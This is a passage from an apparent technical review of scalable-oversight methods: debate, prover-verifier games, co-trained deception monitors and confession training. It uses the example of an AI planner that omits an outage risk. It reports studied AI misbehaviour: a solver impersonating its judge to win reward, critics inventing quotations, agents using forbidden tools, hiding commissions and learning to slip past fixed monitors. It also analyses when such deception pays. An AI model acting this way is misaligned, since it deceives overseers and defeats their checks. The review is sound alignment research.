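| Training | Plans with a tested backup | Descriptions that omit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| Light (β = 0.5) | 36% | 23% |
| Heavy (β = 0.1) | 93% | 40% |

A developer who measured only the backups would choose heavy training and might not notice that omissions had doubled. Farquhar and colleagues make the same general criticism of penalties for drifting from the starting model. The distance a model has moved is a poor guide to how dangerous its new behaviour is or how hard that behaviour is to supervise, and the right strength for the penalty is hard to judge when overseers can't detect the behaviour they want to prevent.

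## Training setups: opponents, monitors and separate rewards for honesty

A developer can also keep rewarding approval but reduce the planner's incentive to mislead. An opponent could tell the reviewer what the description leaves out, a monitor could search the planner's records for omissions, or a separate reward could encourage the planner to admit them. In the earlier calculation, reviewers had to catch 44% of omissions when rejection was the only penalty for being caught. The methods below are meant to catch more omissions, increase the penalty for being caught, or reveal omissions in some other way.

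### One adviser or two opponents

In a setup researchers call consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and a judge who knows less than the model decides whether to accept it. The judge is in much the same position as the head of operations reading a planner's description. In debate, a second model argues for the opposite answer in front of the same judge.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared debate with consultancy using questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. Only the arguing models could read the story, but a tool showed the judges which of the models' quotations came from it. Consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

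Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% without any arguments. Language model judges did so 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive, mainly by having a model write several versions and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones. The arguing models never changed, so the researchers tested selecting persuasive arguments rather than training.

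Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained one version of Llama-3-8B to win debates and another to convince a judge without an opponent, a setup called consultancy. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Consultancy training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 36% to 50% but had no clear effect on accuracy. This result is milder than the decline Khan and colleagues saw and closer to that of Wen and colleagues, who found that approval rose while correctness hardly changed.

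After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant quoted fewer, though its change was barely significant. Almost all the quotes in the consultant's second speech repeated those in its first. The consultant's success with the original judge also did not reliably predict its success with a different one.

The opponent's replies seem to have mattered little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who hadn't read each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate. So seven points of the nine-point gain came from showing the judge a case for each answer. A company might get much of the benefit of a debate by asking a second model to write the case against the migration, without having the two models reply to each other.

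Both experiments relied on quotations that the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to support it. An opponent who tells the head of operations that a trial migration failed can show her the log, but if the opponent's claim is that the real outage risk is 8%, there is no such conclusive evidence to show and she has to compare two estimates.

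### Debate as a source of reward

More recent work has tested debate on harder tasks, with mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for planners because it compares training with and without an opponent. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters.) A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved maths problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the answers were right. In the debate version, the same model that solved the problems also played a critic. If the judge gave the solver a score of r, the critic received 1 − r.

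Without the critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and the judge's checks became shorter and more superficial. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The results after the peak matter more than the two-point difference at the peak, because a developer who can't check answers wouldn't know when to stop training. A developer who trains a planner on approval and can't check its risk figures would have the same problem.

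In early runs, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training without such restrictions teaches models to exploit the judge by default. Even with a limit, a critic facing a weakened judge invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but late in training they conceded as rarely as critics told to attack. Kenton and colleagues also describe a parallel study by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

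An opponent like this could hurt accurate planners most. Suppose it exaggerates the 8% risk stated in an accurate description, so that reviewers approve that description only 30% of the time instead of 50%. A description that omits the risk contains no figure to exaggerate, and reviewers still approve it 90% of the time unless someone notices the omission. The opponent would then have to expose 67% of omissions to deter them, instead of 44%. Rewarding the opponent for every rejection may therefore offset part of the benefit of its finding omissions.

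Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side. The solver exploited this judge faster than it exploited a judge that scored solutions individually. This result makes it a little more plausible that comparisons were a reason why training rewarded false claims so strongly in the shopping experiments.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests when a critic helps a judge, using programming and logic problems and no training. The judge's verdicts were better with debate than with consultancy in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, and in those three its false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings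 are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic who knows no more than the judge has little to add.

The kind of judge may matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its finding in its title, and that finding is awkward for developers who want to replace reviewers with a cheap model during training. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate produced more accurate judgments of disputed factual claims than consultancy did with all five types of judge it tested, in one case by 19 points.

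Debate also relies on the two sides opposing each other, an assumption that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges in its own debate experiments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models allowed to choose a side tended to pick the one that fit the judge's stated outlook rather than their own earlier answers. If the head of operations clearly wants the migration to go ahead, a planner and a critic with that tendency might both lean towards telling her it is safe.

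### A checker trained on honest and misleading answers

A developer can also train the judge to resist misleading arguments. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct. Training alternated between them:

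1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and, after the first round, from earlier rounds' provers.
2. The prover learned two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earned reward for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.
3. The sneaky solutions joined the verifier's examples, and the next round began.

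As the rounds progressed, sneaky provers generally needed more training to find an error the verifier would accept. The researchers also attacked the verifiers with provers rewarded only for convincing them, a pure approval reward. They counted an attack as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power stayed vulnerable until the fourth round. Verifiers ten times larger resisted the attacks after the first round of training, at least for as long as the attacks ran.

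People then checked solutions with a limit of 45 seconds each. Solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer became harder to judge, and eventually almost unreadable. Solutions from the helpful prover became easier and quicker to judge as the rounds went on. By the end, people judged them about as well as solutions from the untrained model, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot as training continued, but that result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers think may be flawed.

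The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. To avoid this loss, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easy to check. The second model resembles the separate describer from the previous section. Accuracy didn't fall, but the paper didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

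The method needs known answers, because training has to label each solution as correct or incorrect. A developer can check declared hours once the work is done. For risks, the developer could plant faults in test servers, such as a backup that can't be restored. A helpful planner would be rewarded for convincing the verifier with descriptions that disclose the fault, and a sneaky planner for convincing it with descriptions that hide the fault. The verifier might then learn to recognize when a description leaves something out. But it would learn this from faults the developer had thought of, and it would have no label showing whether 2% or 8% was the right risk figure for an ordinary migration.

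### A monitor that reads the whole record

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, built on Lang and colleagues' theory of evaluators who see only part of what happened. They added a monitor that reads the agent's whole record. The monitor accuses the agent of deception or clears it, and a third model, the verifier, checks the accusation. The agent receives

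reward from the evaluator − λ × verified deception score

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor earns reward for accusations that the verifier upholds and loses it for unsupported ones. The monitor trains alongside the agent, so it can learn to recognise new ways of misleading.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier, an honest policy outscores every deceptive one if an honest policy is among the best policies and the expected penalty for any deceptive policy exceeds its gain from deception. They define that gain as the amount by which the deceptive policy's gap between apparent and actual performance (J_obs − J in the earlier notation) exceeds the honest policy's gap.

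If omitting the outage risk changes the approval rate but not the plan's true value, the planner again gains 0.4. A monitor that always caught the omission would need to impose a penalty above 0.4 to deter it. With the weakest of the three verifier models in the experiments, the detection rate was 76%, and a monitor with that rate would need a penalty above 0.53. False accusations would raise the required penalty further, because accurate planners would sometimes be penalized too.

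The proof also covers a verifier that makes mistakes, as long as a large enough penalty remains despite them and the verifier's average score for any given claim is always off by less than half a point. A correct accusation should score 1, a correct finding of "no deception" 0, and a false accusation −1. Suppose the agent has been honest. If the verifier's scores are off by up to 0.4, a false accusation scores at most −0.6 and a correct clearance at least −0.4, so the monitor still does better by clearing the agent. If the scores could be off by 0.6, a false accusation might score −0.4 and a correct clearance −0.6, and the monitor would then do better by making the false accusation.

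To keep errors low, the monitor must quote both the suspicious behaviour and the evidence. Simple text matching confirms that the quotations are in the record, and the verifier then judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. Without the text matching, the verifier upheld about half of the invalid accusations, and the agent went back to cheating nearly all the time. With every check in place, the researchers estimated the error at between 0.18 and 0.49, just inside the limit for the weakest verifier. However, they calculated those figures by doubling the larger of the verifier's two average error rates, and the theorem's limit applies to its error on the worst possible case. The experiments therefore don't show that the guarantee applies.

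The agents had three tasks. In role-play, they acted as professionals who had a hidden motive or had made a mistake that only they knew about, and a user questioned them. In a search task, they could look up the correct answers with a forbidden tool. In a shopping task, they could take shortcuts with two restricted tools. Li and colleagues started from agents that reward for task success had already made deceptive, and compared their method with these alternatives:

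| Training of the Qwen3-8B agent | Deception in role-play | Search questions answered without the forbidden tool | Purchases completed without the restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for task success only | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with general safety examples | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent monitors its own reasoning | 74% | 27% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80% | 35% | 77% |
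| Fixed monitor that writes a critique | 97% | 38% | 81% |
| Monitor trained with the agent | 7% | 47% | 86% |
| Smaller monitor trained with the agent | 6% | 48% | 85% |

Fixed monitors did nearly as well as the trained one in the shopping task. The difference was much larger with smaller agents. An agent based on Gemma-3-4B completed 67% of purchases honestly under the trained monitor and none under the fixed critique monitor.

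In role-play, the Qwen3-8B agent was more deceptive after training with either fixed monitor than after training on task success with no monitor. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern during training, where deception under a fixed monitor first fell and then rose sharply. Once a misleading answer got past the monitor, its reward made similar answers more common. One agent recommended expensive brands because it earned secret commissions, and learned to say it had chosen them for their quality. Another admitted a mistake but presented a deliberate act as an accident. A planner could likewise admit that a migration "carries some risk" and explain away the failed trial run.

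Penalising what a monitor flags can teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. OpenAI stated in 2026 that it does not show graders its models' reasoning during training, which avoids this pressure on the reasoning. Li and colleagues instead rely on the monitor to keep detecting the behaviour as the agent learns. This worked with agents of up to 8 billion parameters, even when the monitor was smaller, but a much more capable agent could be harder to monitor.

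The method's biggest limitation for plan review is that its monitor checks a record of actions the agent has already taken, such as a forbidden search. When the head of operations reviews a migration plan, the outage hasn't happened yet, and nothing in the record proves that the risk is 8%.

The record may still contain evidence about the risk. If the planner ran 25 trial migrations, saw two fail, and declared a 2% risk, the monitor could quote both the log and the description. But the monitor would have nothing to quote if the planner never ran a trial, so a penalty for leaving out bad results could teach a planner to skip trials. The developer could counter this by requiring trials, or by treating a risk figure with no recorded basis as a fault.

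### Rewarding the planner for admitting faults

In confession training, the model reports on itself. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer, and rewarded the confession for honesty regardless of how well the main answer did. The confessions rarely left out misbehaviour.

Separate rewards let a planner admit an omission without losing its reward for approval. Suppose an honest confession earns 1 and a dishonest one earns 0. A planner that omits the outage risk and admits it afterwards expects 0.9 for approval and 1 for the confession, or 1.9 in total. If it denies the omission and the grader detects the lie, it expects only 0.9.

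But a planner that disclosed the risk from the start would expect a reward of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The planner gets the most reward by misleading the reviewer and then confessing, so confession training leaves the original 0.4 advantage unchanged. It helps the developer find out about omissions but doesn't give the planner a reason to stop making them.

If the head of operations reads the confession before deciding whether to approve the plan, and her decision affects the planner's reward, admitting the omission makes approval less likely and the planner again has a reason not to confess. The developer could avoid this by hiding confessions from reviewers during training, showing them only when the planner is in use, and keeping those later decisions out of further training.

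The honesty reward also needs a grader that can recognise an honest confession. One option is to train on faults that are easy to check and hope that the model learns to admit other faults too. *Split Personality Training* describes a related method in which models learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and then admitted hidden goals in tests designed to reveal them. It is an open question whether a planner that learned to admit wrong hours would also admit that it had understated a risk.

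*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that stay off while the main model writes its answer, so training the reporter can't change the answer. For a planner, this would keep honesty training from making the plans worse, but it would also leave its descriptions of them as misleading as before.

A confession can't reveal a risk that the model never assessed. Li and colleagues object more generally that confessions depend on models recognising their own defects. In their experiments, agents that monitored their own reasoning deceived the user in at least 74% of role-play cases, although Joglekar and colleagues used a different training method.

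A planner could still confess that it never assessed the risk, which would show whether a missing figure had been withheld or never worked out. If asked in the second report what the 2% was based on, it could honestly answer "nothing" and earn full reward. But a planner that sincerely misjudged the risk at 2% would have nothing to confess.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in what they require, and so in which problems with a migration plan they could bring to light:

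| Method | What it needs | A failed trial run that the planner left out | A risk that the planner never assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A capable opponent, and evidence that the judge can check | Yes, if the opponent can read the logs | Possibly, if the opponent inspects the servers itself |
| Prover-verifier training | Known answers for the training examples | Possibly, if the examples include similar omissions | Only if it resembles a fault from training |
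| Monitor and verifier | The full record, and a reliable verifier | Yes, if the log is in the record | No, unless a missing assessment counts as a fault |
| Confession | A planner that knows what it left out | Yes, if the planner remembers the failure | It could admit only that it made no assessment |

A developer who can check a planner's figures against known values, such as logged hours, can use any of these methods, but can also reward accurate figures directly. Kenton and colleagues' maths results support doing this, since rewarding correct answers directly worked better than debate.

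Debate has an advantage for assessing outage risk because an opponent can look for problems itself instead of relying on what the planner wrote or recorded. But the opponent has to be good enough to find them. Kenton and colleagues had no success in early trials with critics that didn't train alongside the solver, and Elasky and colleagues saw gains only from critics that outperformed the judge. A capable opponent with full access to the servers could show the head of operations an old, untested billing program, but it couldn't prove to her that the chance of an outage was 8%.
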